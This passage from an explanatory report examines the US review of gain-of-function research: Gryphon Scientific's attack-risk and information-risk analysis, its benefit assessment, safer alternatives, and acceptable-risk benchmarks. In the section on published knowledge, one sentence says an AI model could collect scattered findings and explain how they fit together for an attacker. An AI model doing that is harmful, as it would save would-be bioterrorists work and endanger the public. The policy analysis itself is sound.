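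NSABB had expected such difficulties. In its May 2015 framework, it told the contractor, Gryphon, that security scenarios should be plausible but need not follow real cases, since threats keep changing. It asked Gryphon to consider what hostile groups had done or said they wanted to do, what they were technically able to do, and how much a given kind of experiment would help them.

### A semi-quantitative analysis

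Gryphon called its security analysis semi-quantitative. The analysts judged which attacks were plausible and calculated only their consequences. Casagrande described the first part of this work to the board in September 2015. The analysts collected past incidents at American laboratories from public sources and sorted them by who was responsible, what they did and what resulted. The possible perpetrators ranged from foreign intelligence services to lone employees. For each combination, the analysts noted whether it had happened once, several times or never, and whether anyone had the motive and ability to do it. They then compared these threats with laboratories' existing security measures to see which threats were still plausible.

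Gryphon calculated the consequences using the epidemic models from its accident study. The analysts assumed that an attack had already infected either one or ten people, and compared the outcomes for a modified virus and a natural one.

The result is a relative risk. The unknown chance of an accident cancels when analysts compare two viruses, but the chance of an attack may not, because attackers choose which virus to use. If a modified virus attracts people who would have ignored the natural one, the chance of an attack is higher for the modified virus, and the ratio understates the added risk.

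According to NSABB, the most likely attackers were insiders with direct access to dangerous pathogens, or outsiders who worked with or manipulated those insiders. NSABB thought outsiders acting alone had little chance of causing harm, provided that the security systems required by law worked. Kavita Berger of Gryphon told the board in January 2016 that the security data came mainly from public sources and focused on the United States (NSABB 2016, minutes). Incidents that a laboratory or government kept secret are therefore probably missing.

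### The break-even frequency

Since Gryphon could not estimate how often attacks would happen, it asked how often they would *have* to happen to be as dangerous as accidents. The comparison was with covert releases, in which someone infects a member of the public without anyone noticing. Once an outbreak has begun, it hardly matters whether an accident or an attack started it. Before that point the difference is large, because the health checks and isolation that limit spread from laboratory workers do not cover an unsuspecting member of the public. A covert release is therefore much more likely to start an outbreak than a laboratory infection is, and can be much rarer for the same risk:

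> break-even frequency = laboratory infections per year × (chance that a laboratory infection starts an outbreak ÷ chance that a covert release starts one)

Casagrande put the break-even frequency at once every 50 to 200 years. Figures from the accident study show how an answer of this size can arise. One of the rates Gryphon considered for American influenza laboratories was three infections in 20 years, or 0.15 a year, and about 2 percent of such infections would start a local outbreak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of covert releases would do so:

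> 0.15 × (0.02 ÷ 0.5) = 0.006 per year, or about once in 170 years

With ten infections in 20 years instead of three, the answer is once in 50 years.

Casagrande argued that thefts and similar events were frequent enough, relative to this threshold, for biosecurity to deserve as much consideration as biosafety. Inglesby, who commented on the assessment at the January meeting, found this notable because accidents had dominated the debate for three years.

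Besides the break-even figure, the argument requires an estimate of how often covert releases happen, and Gryphon had no good one. Casagrande counted thefts of infected material among the relevant events, but a theft matters only if it leads to a member of the public catching the virus. If one theft in ten led to an infection, thefts would have to occur every 5 to 20 years to match the risk of accidents. Both sides of the comparison must also cover the same laboratories. If there is one incident every 20 years among all high-containment laboratories, and a tenth of them do the research in question, that tenth can expect one only every 200 years, assuming that all are equally exposed.

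The historical record cannot establish the rate of covert releases either. By a statistical rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, it would take about 150 years without a covert release to rule out a rate of one every 50 years with 95 percent confidence, and about 600 years to rule out one every 200 years. These figures hold only if the rate stays constant, and Inglesby told the board that past security incidents might be a poor guide to future ones.

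The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the accident estimates. If laboratories had only one infection in 20 years, the same calculation would give a break-even frequency of once in 500 years. Even extremely rare attacks would then seem to deserve attention, but only because the accident risk they had to match was so small. The break-even frequency compares the two risks and cannot show that either is large.

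Casagrande's slides recommended equal consideration of security and safety breaches, but according to the minutes, Casagrande concluded that security breaches "pose at least as much risk" as safety breaches. This is reasonable for a single event, since a covert release is more likely to start an outbreak, but Gryphon had not shown it for the total risk over a year, which also depends on how often breaches occur. Gigi Kwik Gronvall of the UPMC Center for Health Security told the same meeting that accidents were the main source of risk and that policy should concentrate on them, and Gryphon could not refute this with its numbers.

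The calculation does support the weaker claim that attacks could be too rare to show up in the historical record and still matter as much as accidents. That is a good reason to examine security, though not necessarily to spend as much on it as on safety. The right division of money depends on how much each precaution reduces the risk, and some safety precautions do little against an attacker. For example, health monitoring works well when an exposed worker reports a mistake, but not when an insider hides what happened. Jonathan Moreno of the University of Pennsylvania advised the board to look at safety and security separately.

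### The information-risk test

Published knowledge can reach anyone and cannot be withdrawn, whereas the threats described so far require access to a laboratory. According to Selgelid, critics have argued since the first controversial experiments of the early 2000s that papers published in full detail give would-be bioterrorists "recipes." Many defenders of publication acknowledged some danger but thought the benefits were greater.

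Gryphon tried to make this dispute more tractable by treating information risk as a sequence of questions, which Casagrande set out in January 2016:

1. Would the knowledge help someone cause harm? The comparison is with natural pathogens, so knowledge that gives an attacker no advantage over what nature already provides does not count.
2. Is it already public? If a method for achieving the harmful result is in print, Gryphon considered the information risk "already realized (none remains)."
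3. How much skill does it need? A simple method is usable by more people than one that demands years of training.
4. Who has both the motive and the ability to use it? Knowledge adds little risk if those who want to cause harm can't apply it and those who can apply it don't want to.

Gryphon gave no probability for any of these steps. The first two exclude knowledge that is harmless or already published, and the other two help to judge how serious the remaining information risk is.

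According to NSABB's working group, Gryphon concluded that the information risk from future studies of the three kinds of virus appeared small, because most of the information of interest was already published and attackers could easily find information about other pathogens that would suit them better. The working group added that scientific advances could change this assessment. Its summary was more reassuring than Gryphon's slides, which listed a significant remaining information risk for some of the viruses.

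### Does published knowledge carry no remaining risk?

Gryphon's rule is sound because a funding agency considering a new experiment needs to know what it would add to the existing danger. If the dangerous knowledge is already public, refusing funding doesn't keep it from an attacker, but may deprive legitimate scientists of a useful result. Gryphon compared modified viruses with natural ones for the same reason. Secrecy can also cause accidents, since, as NSABB pointed out, scientists might unwittingly repeat a dangerous experiment if nobody had published the first one.

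A published method is still dangerous, so it is misleading to say that no risk remains. The agency has only lost the chance to prevent that danger by withholding the method. The rule also assigns all the risk to the first paper that describes a method and treats later papers as harmless, even if they explain it better. Each publication therefore makes the next one easier to approve.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, challenged the rule at the January meeting, arguing that people could misuse new combinations of information as well as new information. For example, a harmful project could depend on five findings, each published in a different paper. Under Gryphon's rule, none of the five carries any remaining risk. Yet someone who collected them, discarded the results that turned out to be wrong and explained how the rest fit together would save an attacker a great deal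 of work. The same objection applies to an AI model that can do this on request.

Defenders of the rule can reply that anyone skilled enough to carry out the project could also find the papers, and that anyone who can't find them would fail in the laboratory anyway. This is probably true of most people with very high or very low skill. It is less convincing for people in between, such as a competent technician who has never worked with the pathogen and does not know which results to trust. The risk a summary adds depends on how many such people there are and how many of them mean harm, and Gryphon had no way to count them.

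Methods also become easier over time. At the December 2014 symposium, Relman listed trends in science and technology over time among the issues for discussion, according to the National Academies. If 1,000 people can use a published method, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it for an attack, the expected frequency is one attack in 1,000 years. If better equipment lets 100,000 people use the method, with the same chance of misusing it, the frequency rises to one in ten years, even though nobody has published anything new about the pathogen.

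Gryphon's third question partly addresses this objection, because reviewers can treat a much simpler version of a known method as new information. But they will only catch the simplification if it appears in a proposal or paper they have to review. No one reviews general laboratory technology for this purpose, and it can also make a known method simpler, so an assessor would have to repeat the test from time to time, even for old knowledge.

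Tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, complicates the rule further. Much laboratory work depends on skills that scientists learn by doing and seldom write down, such as recognizing when a procedure is going wrong. A published paper therefore helps an attacker less than critics fear. But if an attacker is held back by lacking these skills, some of the risk remains after publication, and a person who teaches them adds to that risk without revealing any new finding.

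Gryphon had some evidence on how such skills spread. Casagrande reported three case studies of other laboratories taking up earlier lines of research. Some lines hardly spread, while the most popular reached about 30 groups in the United States and 70 worldwide. A little under a third of the laboratories had a personnel link to those that did the work in its first three years. The others apparently managed without hiring anyone from the pioneers, which suggests that a trained team can often learn a method from publications. However, the network analysis was based on identifying junior authors who later led their own groups, so it may have missed scientists who learned through visits and collaborations. These were also professional laboratories, so their success is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do with the same papers, with or without a good teacher.

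Teaching the necessary skills takes time and usually happens in institutions where colleagues would notice odd behavior, which gives some protection against a stranger who wants to learn. It protects less against insiders, whom Gryphon considered the most likely threat, because they already have the skills.

Relman had described several ways people might misuse published work. Casagrande agreed that many were possible but argued that an attacker would gain little by enhancing a virus that already spreads easily. This is a strong argument if attackers choose the most practical means available. Relman doubted that anyone could know the motives of all possible attackers. Some may want notoriety or misjudge what would work. Drew Endy, a member of the board, worried that declaring certain research unacceptable might attract malevolent people to it. Relman thought such norms were still worth stating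 because they would alert scientists who had not considered the consequences of their work.

Relman also objected that well-intentioned scientists may repeat a published experiment in a laboratory with weaker safety standards. The board's framework had included such repetition under information risk, but Gryphon's test covered only intentional harm, and Gryphon studied how research spreads separately. This matters for the "none remains" rule because even if a second paper on a known method gives an attacker no new information, it may encourage more laboratories to take up the work, and each of them adds its own risk of an accident.

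## Benefits compared with alternative research

NSABB wanted to know which benefits of gain-of-function research were unique. In *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani similarly asked Fouchier and Kawaoka whether such studies had any public health benefit that safer research could not achieve and that outweighed the risk. Selgelid writes that Lipsitch and several co-authors wanted assessors to judge experiments by their marginal benefit, meaning what they add to the results of safer approaches.

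People who accept this standard can still disagree about what the alternatives can do. Gryphon's benefit assessment was mostly an attempt to find out.

### How Gryphon studied the benefits

Gryphon began with the published debate. Casagrande told the board in January 2016 that the analysts had collected every argument for and against the research, asked each author to explain further, and then looked for evidence to confirm or refute each argument. Both critics of the research and the people who did it therefore had some influence on the study.

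The analysts also interviewed 86 people over the whole assessment, according to *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016). They included influenza and coronavirus researchers at every level from graduate student to laboratory head, scientists who worked on other subjects, and representatives of government and industry. Gryphon Scientific prepared separate questions for vaccine makers, people who work on disease surveillance, and public health policymakers. These groups matter because a virologist can explain what an experiment might reveal, but a vaccine maker is a better judge of whether the result would change how anyone makes vaccines.

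The interviewers first asked what was missing from current knowledge, vaccines and drugs. They then asked how gain-of-function research might help, whether other methods could provide the same knowledge or practical benefit, and whether gain-of-function research would be quicker or more conclusive. They also asked what might delay or prevent a benefit.

In September 2015, Casagrande showed the board how the analysts would use the answers. They started from a gap in public health, listed the innovations that might close it, and marked the ones that gain-of-function research could support. This order helps avoid the common mistake of crediting an experiment with the whole value of solving a problem that several other lines of work might also solve.

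Gryphon's working definition of a unique benefit covered research that could fill a gap "uniquely, more effectively, or more rapidly" than the alternatives. A benefit can therefore count as unique even if a safer method would eventually deliver it. In that case, the research adds only the value of getting the result sooner.

The analysts also considered the risks of the alternatives. Computer modeling cannot cause an infection, although its results may carry information risk. Other alternatives use natural viruses, which can infect laboratory workers. Casagrande gave this as one reason for using natural viruses as the baseline in the accident study.

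### Unique and replaceable benefits

Gryphon reached different conclusions for different uses of the research. The table summarizes the main ones from Casagrande's January 2016 presentation. An animal model is a laboratory animal that develops a disease resembling the human one.

| Use of gain-of-function research | Gryphon's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Raising the yield of influenza vaccine viruses | Unique: no other way to improve production in the near term |
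| Developing and licensing new influenza drugs | Unique |
| Developing and licensing new coronavirus drugs | Critical |
| Creating animal models of coronavirus disease | Critical |
| Understanding how coronaviruses adapt to new species | Unique benefits, but alternatives exist |
| Advising on influenza drugs and pandemic preparedness | Useful, but alternatives exist |
| Assessing the pandemic risk of animal influenza viruses | Useful, but other data contribute more |

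The entry on how coronaviruses adapt to new species seems contradictory, but it makes sense under Gryphon's wider definition if the alternatives can address the same question only more slowly or less conclusively.

Gryphon found most clearly that gain-of-function research was irreplaceable in vaccine production and drug development. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments, which had started the controversy, defended them largely as a way to recognize dangerous viruses in nature, but Gryphon thought other data contributed more to that use. The finding that some gain-of-function research is irreplaceable is therefore a good argument against banning the whole category, but a poor defense of the H5N1 experiments.

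### Vaccine production

Manufacturers of conventional influenza vaccines grow the vaccine virus in eggs or cells, and a virus that grows poorly slows production. Gryphon described the resulting gap in pandemic preparedness, with no vaccine available until at least six months after a pandemic begins. Researchers can shorten production by modifying vaccine viruses to give higher yields.

Casagrande's September presentation compared this approach with the alternatives. Manufacturers could add an adjuvant, an ingredient that lets them use less vaccine material in each dose. They could develop new types of vaccine that are faster to make, or a universal vaccine that works against many strains. Governments could also stockpile vaccines before a pandemic.

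Each option faced barriers. Only one pandemic vaccine with an adjuvant had a license, licensing a new vaccine was slow and expensive, and governments had limited money for stockpiles. The modified vaccine viruses might need a license too, but manufacturers could use them in their existing production system. This probably explains why Gryphon judged these viruses the only way to improve production in the near term.

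"Near term" is an important limit because higher yields stop saving lives once a new type of vaccine makes them unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that higher yields would save 1,000 lives a year, starting three years from now. The research would save 7,000 lives if the new vaccine arrived in ten years, but only 2,000 if it arrived in five. An assessor therefore has to forecast progress in the competing technology as well as in the research under review. Such forecasts can go wrong quickly. In 2020, less than five years after Gryphon reported, manufacturers brought mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 into public use within a year of the publication of the virus's genome, without having to grow the virus. Influenza is a different problem, but few people in 2015 would have expected any new type of vaccine to arrive so fast.

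Supporters of the H5N1 experiments had also argued that creating a transmissible virus in the laboratory would let manufacturers prepare a vaccine against it in advance. Gryphon's finding on yields does not support this claim. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) replied that researchers could explore only a few of the ways a virus might adapt to people, so the next pandemic virus might not match the stockpiled vaccine. They added that developers had made many vaccines, perhaps all, without a detailed molecular understanding of how the diseases spread.

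### Pandemic risk assessment

Governments cannot prepare a vaccine against every influenza virus found in animals. Health officials therefore assess which ones are most likely to cause a pandemic to choose targets for pre-pandemic vaccines, which manufacturers develop before a virus begins to spread among people. Gain-of-function experiments can help by showing which genetic changes help a virus spread among mammals. If a sample from a poultry farm contains a virus with one of those changes, officials have a reason to give that virus more attention.

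According to Casagrande, gain-of-function data were particularly helpful when a virus had just emerged. At that point, officials may have its genetic sequence but very few human cases to study. Later, they can learn more from the cases and from tests on the natural virus.

Lipsitch and Galvani doubted that warnings of this kind would arrive in time. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic avian influenza, involving over 5 million birds. A major public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds in those years, fewer than one per outbreak, and most were over eight months old when they became public.

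They also doubted that governments would respond to such a warning. Most live bird markets in China stayed open even after researchers found that H7N9 viruses from human patients could spread through the air between ferrets, which is stronger evidence of danger than a similarity between genetic sequences.

The same genetic change can also have different effects in different strains. Lipsitch and Galvani concluded that a list of worrying changes was unlikely to give reliable predictions. Some supporters of the research concluded instead that scientists should continue the experiments until they can predict a virus's behavior. This argument is reasonable if predictions are improving, but it equally supports safer experiments on the same problem.

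An unreliable sign can still help officials decide which viruses to study first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one animal virus in 1,000 could start a pandemic, and that a certain change appears in 80 percent of those viruses and 5 percent of the others. A virus with the change then has about a 1.6 percent chance of being dangerous, 16 times the average. That might justify more tests and a trial batch of vaccine, but hardly closing markets, since more than 98 percent of such warnings would be false. The sign is therefore most useful for cheap precautions, which is roughly how Gryphon described its value.

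### Why the benefits have no numbers

In September 2015, Casagrande told NSABB that Gryphon would not provide the benefit probabilities the board had asked for. Instead, the analysts would describe the barriers to each benefit, which readers could use to judge which benefits were more likely. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that Gryphon "did not even attempt" to assess the benefits quantitatively.

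Farquhar and colleagues argued that the benefits of research are harder to estimate than accidents. Analysts often can't even list an experiment's possible outcomes in advance. Critics of the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus, for example, complained that its supporters promised only vague future benefits. The scientists who did the work later said it had helped in managing the 2009 influenza pandemic, a claim Farquhar and colleagues found plausible. An assessor could hardly have calculated the chance of that benefit beforehand.

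Casagrande returned to the problem with Daniel Greene in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (2022). They pointed out that benefits take a long time to arrive, reach people unevenly, and depend on economic and political conditions outside the laboratory. They also noted that experts in many fields are poor at forecasting technology, even over short periods. These difficulties don't justify replacing numerical estimates with verbal claims, because a scientist who writes that an experiment "could lead to better vaccines" is also making a forecast, and nobody can check it.

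Some benefits were easier to estimate than others. Gryphon compiled figures on deaths and costs from influenza and coronaviruses, which at least show how much harm there is to prevent. For its accident study, it planned to simulate pandemics with a model that federal health agencies already used to compare outbreak responses. The same model could presumably have estimated how many deaths a vaccine would avert if it arrived a month earlier. Farquhar and colleagues' argument is convincing for basic research but weaker for vaccine yields, where everyone knew how the result would be used.

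### Calculating an expected benefit

A quantified benefit would need at least five terms:

> expected benefit = chance the research succeeds × chance the result is used × harm averted × chance no alternative supplies it × discount for delay

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the chance of use is the chance that someone uses the result if the research succeeds. The harm averted is the number of deaths that this use would prevent. The discount reduces the value of distant benefits, partly because the threat may have disappeared by the time they arrive. With a discount rate of *r* per year and a delay of *t* years, the discount is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*.

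Consider an experiment to find a warning sign in an animal influenza virus. All the following numbers are invented. The experiment has a 50 percent chance of finding a reliable sign. There is a 10 percent chance that surveillance then detects the sign in time and officials act on it, which would prevent 100,000 deaths. The chance that no safer research would have given an equally good warning is 20 percent. The benefit arrives in ten years, and the discount rate is 3 percent, so the discount is 0.74:

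> 0.5 × 0.1 × 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.74 = 740 lives

The expected benefit of this experiment is fewer than 1,000 lives saved, even though a supporter could truthfully say that it might save 100,000. The next table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

| Term | Low and high values (invented) | Lives saved | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the research succeeds | 25% to 75% | 370 to 1,120 | 3 |
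| Chance the result is used | 2% to 30% | 150 to 2,230 | 15 |
| Deaths averted | 30,000 to 300,000 | 220 to 2,230 | 10 |
| Chance no alternative supplies it | 2% to 90% | 70 to 3,350 | 45 |
| Delay | 20 years to 5 years | 550 to 860 | 1.6 |

The chance that no alternative supplies the benefit has the largest effect. Its range is invented like the others, but people in the debate did disagree widely about this chance. According to the National Academies, Relman said at the December 2014 symposium that other approaches would provide the critical knowledge "in almost every case," which suggests a chance of a few percent. Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall, who defended the research, wrote that it had already produced important information "not available from any other source," which suggests a chance close to 100 percent.

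The chance of success matters much less, because a well-designed experiment rarely has a very low chance of succeeding. Yet Farquhar and colleagues note that grant reviewers concentrate on a proposal's scientific promise. Reviewers who judge that well may know little about whether a surveillance agency would use the result or whether another method would work as well. Gryphon compared each use of the research with its alternatives, so it did at least study the term with the most influence in this example, though it didn't quantify it.

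The dominant term can vary by case. For vaccine yields, Gryphon found no near-term alternative, so the chance that no alternative supplies the benefit starts close to 100 percent. The main uncertainties are then how soon manufacturers could use the modified viruses and how long a new type of vaccine would take to replace them.

The experiment in the example saves about 2 lives if every term takes its low value and about 52,000 if every term takes its high value. Published estimates of the accident risk had differed far more widely, yet readers could still see from the calculations which assumptions accounted for the differences. Estimates of benefits could have served the same purpose, though Gryphon might reasonably have thought that so wide a range would not help the board.

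### Who supplied the evidence

Much of the evidence about benefits came from people whose careers depended on the research. Meyer and Casagrande reported researchers' concerns that pauses could prolong a student's training and force small laboratories to close, and that restrictions would make it harder to win grants and publish papers. Many of the same researchers said that studies without gain-of-function methods were less rigorous. They may well be right, but Lipsitch and Galvani had asked in 2014 for an assessment not dominated by people with an interest in doing or funding the research.

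Gryphon still had good reasons to interview these researchers, because few other people knew what the methods could and couldn't do. It also spoke to people who would use the results, and it checked the arguments of both sides. The researchers told Gryphon they were keen to use less risky methods wherever possible, but that this was difficult because, although scientists can often work with a weakened strain instead of a dangerous one, they do not know how well the results apply to the natural virus.

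Meyer and Casagrande say that studies to answer that question are hard to fund and publish because reviewers do not consider them ground-breaking. Some reviewers asked for gain-of-function experiments before they would accept a paper. An alternative may therefore look inferior partly because nobody has paid to test it. An assessor who compares the methods as they stand will tend to favor the established one, whose benefits will continue to look unique until an agency funds the comparison.

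Gryphon also often described benefits as possible without indicating how likely they were. Casagrande's January slides state, for example, that some influenza research has "potential" to improve seasonal vaccines. A reader can't tell whether the chance is 2 percent or 60 percent. The list of barriers helps to rank the benefits, but two benefits with the same barriers may have very different chances of being realized.

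Greene and Casagrande later proposed avoiding this problem by using the maximum possible benefit instead of estimating the likely one. A reviewer assumes that the research works perfectly and protects everyone from the disease, so the harm the pathogen would otherwise cause is an upper bound on the benefit. If an experiment's risk is greater than this upper bound, the reviewer can reject the experiment without deciding whether the scientists' hopes are realistic.

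Their framework turns this idea into six yes-or-no questions that a reviewer can answer without special expertise. They mainly cover whether the pathogen is already circulating in people or domestic animals, whether the variants under study are circulating or likely to evolve, and whether the work is meant to produce a countermeasure such as a vaccine. The answers lead to one of five ratings, from "more certain" to "extremely uncertain" benefits. Research on a common disease rates much higher than research on a modified virus that is unlikely to arise in nature.

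A defender of gain-of-function research could object that some experiments are meant to find out whether a dangerous variant could arise. Greene and Casagrande let reviewers use only existing data, so such an experiment gets no credit for what it might discover. This restriction lets reviewers apply the framework before the research begins, but it also builds in some caution toward research on threats that have not yet appeared.

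The upper bound itself can be very uncertain for these threats. The World Health Organization recorded 939 human cases of H5N1 from 2003 to November 2024, nearly half of them fatal, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024). That is about 20 deaths a year. But if H5N1 has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, or 500 times as many. The probability and the pandemic death toll in this example are invented, and no one has reliable figures for either. An upper bound works much better for a disease that is already widespread.

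### The case for safer alternatives

Lipsitch and Galvani took their standard from the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles for experiments on human subjects. The code requires that an experiment yield results for the good of society that other methods cannot provide. They argued that this requirement should apply even more strongly to research that puts the public at risk, because the public, unlike volunteers in a trial, has not agreed to take part.

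Lipsitch and Galvani listed safer ways to study how influenza adapts to people. Scientists can build computer models of viral proteins, test single proteins, work with viruses that cannot reproduce, and compare the genetic sequences of human and bird viruses. They can also study seasonal viruses, to which many people already have some immunity. Most of these methods are cheaper than experiments with dangerous viruses, so researchers can examine many more variants for the same money. Lipsitch and Galvani also wanted more work on universal vaccines and faster vaccine manufacture, which could reduce deaths whichever virus caused the next pandemic.

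Greene and Casagrande call an option strictly dominant when it has both lower risk and greater benefit. If the safer research is strictly dominant, nobody has to weigh lives against knowledge. The missing numbers would also matter much less, because a reviewer would need to know only which option was better, not by how much.

The alternatives have limits, however. A single protein cannot show how a complete virus spreads between animals. Lipsitch and Galvani acknowledged that scientists would ultimately need intact viruses to understand transmission fully, and Relman accepted that the riskier experiments might sometimes reveal things that other methods would miss. The researchers Gryphon interviewed thought that studies of how viruses work were less rigorous when they relied on alternatives alone.

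Whether a benefit appears unique also depends on how broadly one defines the purpose of the research. Under the government's 2013 funding rules, an experiment could go ahead only if no feasible and safer method would address "the same scientific question." Lipsitch and Galvani wanted to ask instead whether safer research could bring the same benefit to public health. Only an experiment on ferrets can fully show which changes allow H5N1 to spread between ferrets, but there are many other ways to reduce deaths in an influenza pandemic, including better vaccines.

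Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, made a related objection to the P3CO framework, arguing that its rule on alternatives ignored how different experiments can serve the same values. This is a serious problem with the narrow test, since applicants can make almost any experiment look irreplaceable by describing its question precisely enough. The broad test can be unfair to the proposed experiment, because a universal vaccine might never work and a funding agency may be able to afford both projects. A reasonable compromise is to compare an experiment with other work that the same money could fund and that has a realistic chance of producing the same practical result within a similar time.

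Some scientists think knowledge is valuable even if nobody can foresee a use for it. Greene and Casagrande describe a dispute over whether knowledge from gain-of-function research is valuable for its own sake or only for its public health benefits. They classify such knowledge as scientific merit, which they would assess separately from those benefits. Supporters of basic research can also point out that discoveries often prove useful in unexpected ways, as may have happened with the 1918 virus.

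The possibility of unexpected discoveries is a good argument for funding basic science, but a weaker one for funding a dangerous experiment, because safer research can also lead to them. Unless there is some reason to expect more of them from the dangerous experiment, the unforeseen benefits of the two options are roughly equal, and the dangerous one still carries extra risk.

### Later evidence on the benefits

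In 2024, researchers still disagreed about what the twelve-year-old H5N1 experiments had achieved. An NIH spokesperson told Undark that earlier H5N1 projects had shown scientists which changes in the virus posed a greater threat to people. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, said that researchers now look for changes similar to those the Fouchier and Kawaoka teams found, and that viruses with such changes get priority for risk assessment and vaccine development. Lipsitch questioned whether changes found in the laboratory were likely to occur in nature, and said the research had provided nothing new that could help develop countermeasures against H5N1 in people.

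Sutton's account is good evidence that someone uses the results, though critics had doubted anyone would. But it does not show how many lives their use has saved, or whether officials would have chosen different viruses without the experiments. To find out, someone would have to review past choices of vaccine targets and work out which depended on gain-of-function data.

The history of H7N9 gives the critics some support. Between 2013 and 2017, the virus infected nearly 1,600 people and killed about 600. Human infections dwindled after China began a national campaign in 2017 to vaccinate chickens, which did not require knowing how the virus might adapt to people. In 2024, when H5N1 was spreading among dairy cattle in the United States and had infected more than 60 people there, Sutton wanted gain-of-function research on how the virus might evolve. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had defended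 such research for years, suggested that health authorities might simply stockpile H5N1 vaccines.

Broader counts of useful research provide little evidence about the value of these experiments. In August 2023, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, reported that about 24 percent of the publications it had identified were related to vaccine development. Its count included research that removes functions from microbes as well as research that adds them, and most of this work has nothing to do with creating a pandemic virus. The same year, more than 100 scientists published a list of useful gain-of-function experiments that included cancer treatments and hardier crops alongside the H5N1 work. As with Gryphon's findings, the benefits of the whole category are much easier to demonstrate than the benefits of its most dangerous experiments.

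The lack of a clear success is only weak evidence against the research, because scientists have done very few experiments of this kind. NIH told Undark in late 2024 that it was not funding any. If ten such studies each had a 5 percent chance of producing a major benefit within a decade, there would be about a 60 percent chance that none of them did.

COVID-19 did not settle the dispute either. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) wrote that the pandemic had validated some of each camp's arguments and cast doubt on others. The Congressional Research Service (July 2025) still described scientists as divided over whether gain-of-function research leads to vaccines and drugs, and whether computer modeling and other methods could be just as effective.

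## Weighing risks against benefits and setting acceptable risk

By early 2016, NSABB had both parts of Gryphon's assessment and had to turn them into advice on funding. The accident study gave ratios of expected deaths, while the benefit study gave verbal judgments such as "unique" and "critical." In its May 2016 draft, NSABB's working group acknowledged that the assessment therefore did not allow a direct comparison of a proposed project's risks and benefits.

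Putting numbers on the benefits would have solved only part of the problem, because Gryphon also had no reliable estimate of how many deaths the same work on an unmodified virus would cause. Suppose the invented experiment from the previous section, which would save 740 lives, carries 25 times the accident risk of the unmodified work. If the unmodified work would cause one expected death, the modification adds 24, far fewer than the lives saved, but if it would cause 100, the modification adds 2,400. The added deaths equal the lives saved when the unmodified work would cause about 31.

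Selgelid, whose ethical analysis NIH had commissioned for the review, argued that some disagreements would remain even if everything were measured accurately. Two people who accept the same probabilities can still disagree about whether scientific knowledge is valuable for its own sake, how much a life saved in twenty years counts against a life lost now, or whether a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. Selgelid accepted that an assessment could be enough to settle the matter if it showed enormous benefits at negligible risk, or the reverse. Gain-of-function research was probably not such a clear case, since people had argued about it for more than four years.

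### The missing benchmark

Casagrande reached a similar conclusion from the risk side, in slides dated February 2016 for the National Academies symposium that March. A *risk benchmark* is an agreed level of risk against which people judge whether an activity is acceptable. Casagrande wrote that, without a benchmark for work with natural viruses, nobody could effectively interpret a relative or absolute risk estimate for a modified virus. Even with an absolute estimate of, for example, one expected death per 100 laboratory-years, an agency would still have to decide whether that was too many.

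Casagrande suspected that much of the dispute came from differing opinions about the "baseline acceptable risk." This is only partly right, since Fouchier and his critics also disagreed about the probability of an accident by a factor of millions. But it does explain why better data might not have ended the argument. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016), Casagrande had already told the board in January that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the assessment and should not be the basis for policy. Casagrande said it would be more useful to determine what level of risk was acceptable.

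The slides also raised a question about whether the funding policy was consistent. The government had stopped funding experiments that might create dangerous viruses, but it still funded work with natural viruses, some of which posed a greater pandemic risk than most of the modified ones. Whether a virus is natural or modified does not in itself change how many people an accident would kill.

One argument for regulating modified viruses more strictly than natural ones is that people may catch a natural virus anyway, so a laboratory that studies it adds only a little to an existing danger, whereas a laboratory that creates a virus may add a new one. This argument works for viruses that are still circulating, but not for the SARS virus or the 1918 influenza virus, which Casagrande gave as examples of viruses that no longer existed in nature. Treating natural and modified viruses consistently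 could also mean stricter rules for natural viruses instead of looser ones for modified viruses. When agencies fund a kind of research, they show that they tolerate its risk, but not that anyone has compared the risk with the benefits.

Casagrande wanted policymakers to set one maximum tolerable risk for work with pathogens that exist now, another for work with those that are extinct or might evolve, and one for each level of laboratory containment. The same limits would apply regardless of the pathogen or what researchers did to it. Gryphon could not propose the figures itself, partly because its contract covered only influenza and coronaviruses, while other pathogens could pose similar risks.

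### How a different comparison virus changed the results

Nobody had set a benchmark, so Gryphon chose its own. The summaries of its draft report compared modified viruses with the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Casagrande later explained that there had been little discussion of halting work with the natural 1918 virus, so the firm considered it a reasonable benchmark for "maximum allowable risk."

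Few changes to a virus look serious when the comparison is the 1918 virus, which caused the deadliest influenza pandemic on record. In the January slides, Casagrande reported that only one of the kinds of modification studied significantly increased the risk from pandemic influenza viruses, and only in rich countries. At the January meeting, Inglesby objected to treating the 1918 virus as the threshold of acceptable risk, and Lipsitch said that Gryphon had not justified it. Daniel Jernigan of the CDC, who spoke mainly about the benefits of the research, also questioned the choice. Casagrande replied that the full report allowed readers to compare a modified virus with any strain they chose. But most readers of a 1,001-page report start with the summary, and Jeffrey Miller, a board member, asked Gryphon to add other comparisons to the summary, if possible before the March symposium.

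In the symposium slides, two kinds of modification counted as increasing the risk from pandemic viruses, although neither had in January. Casagrande also added a comparison virus, from the 1957 pandemic, and reported that one kind of modification could raise its risk by a factor of 10 or more.

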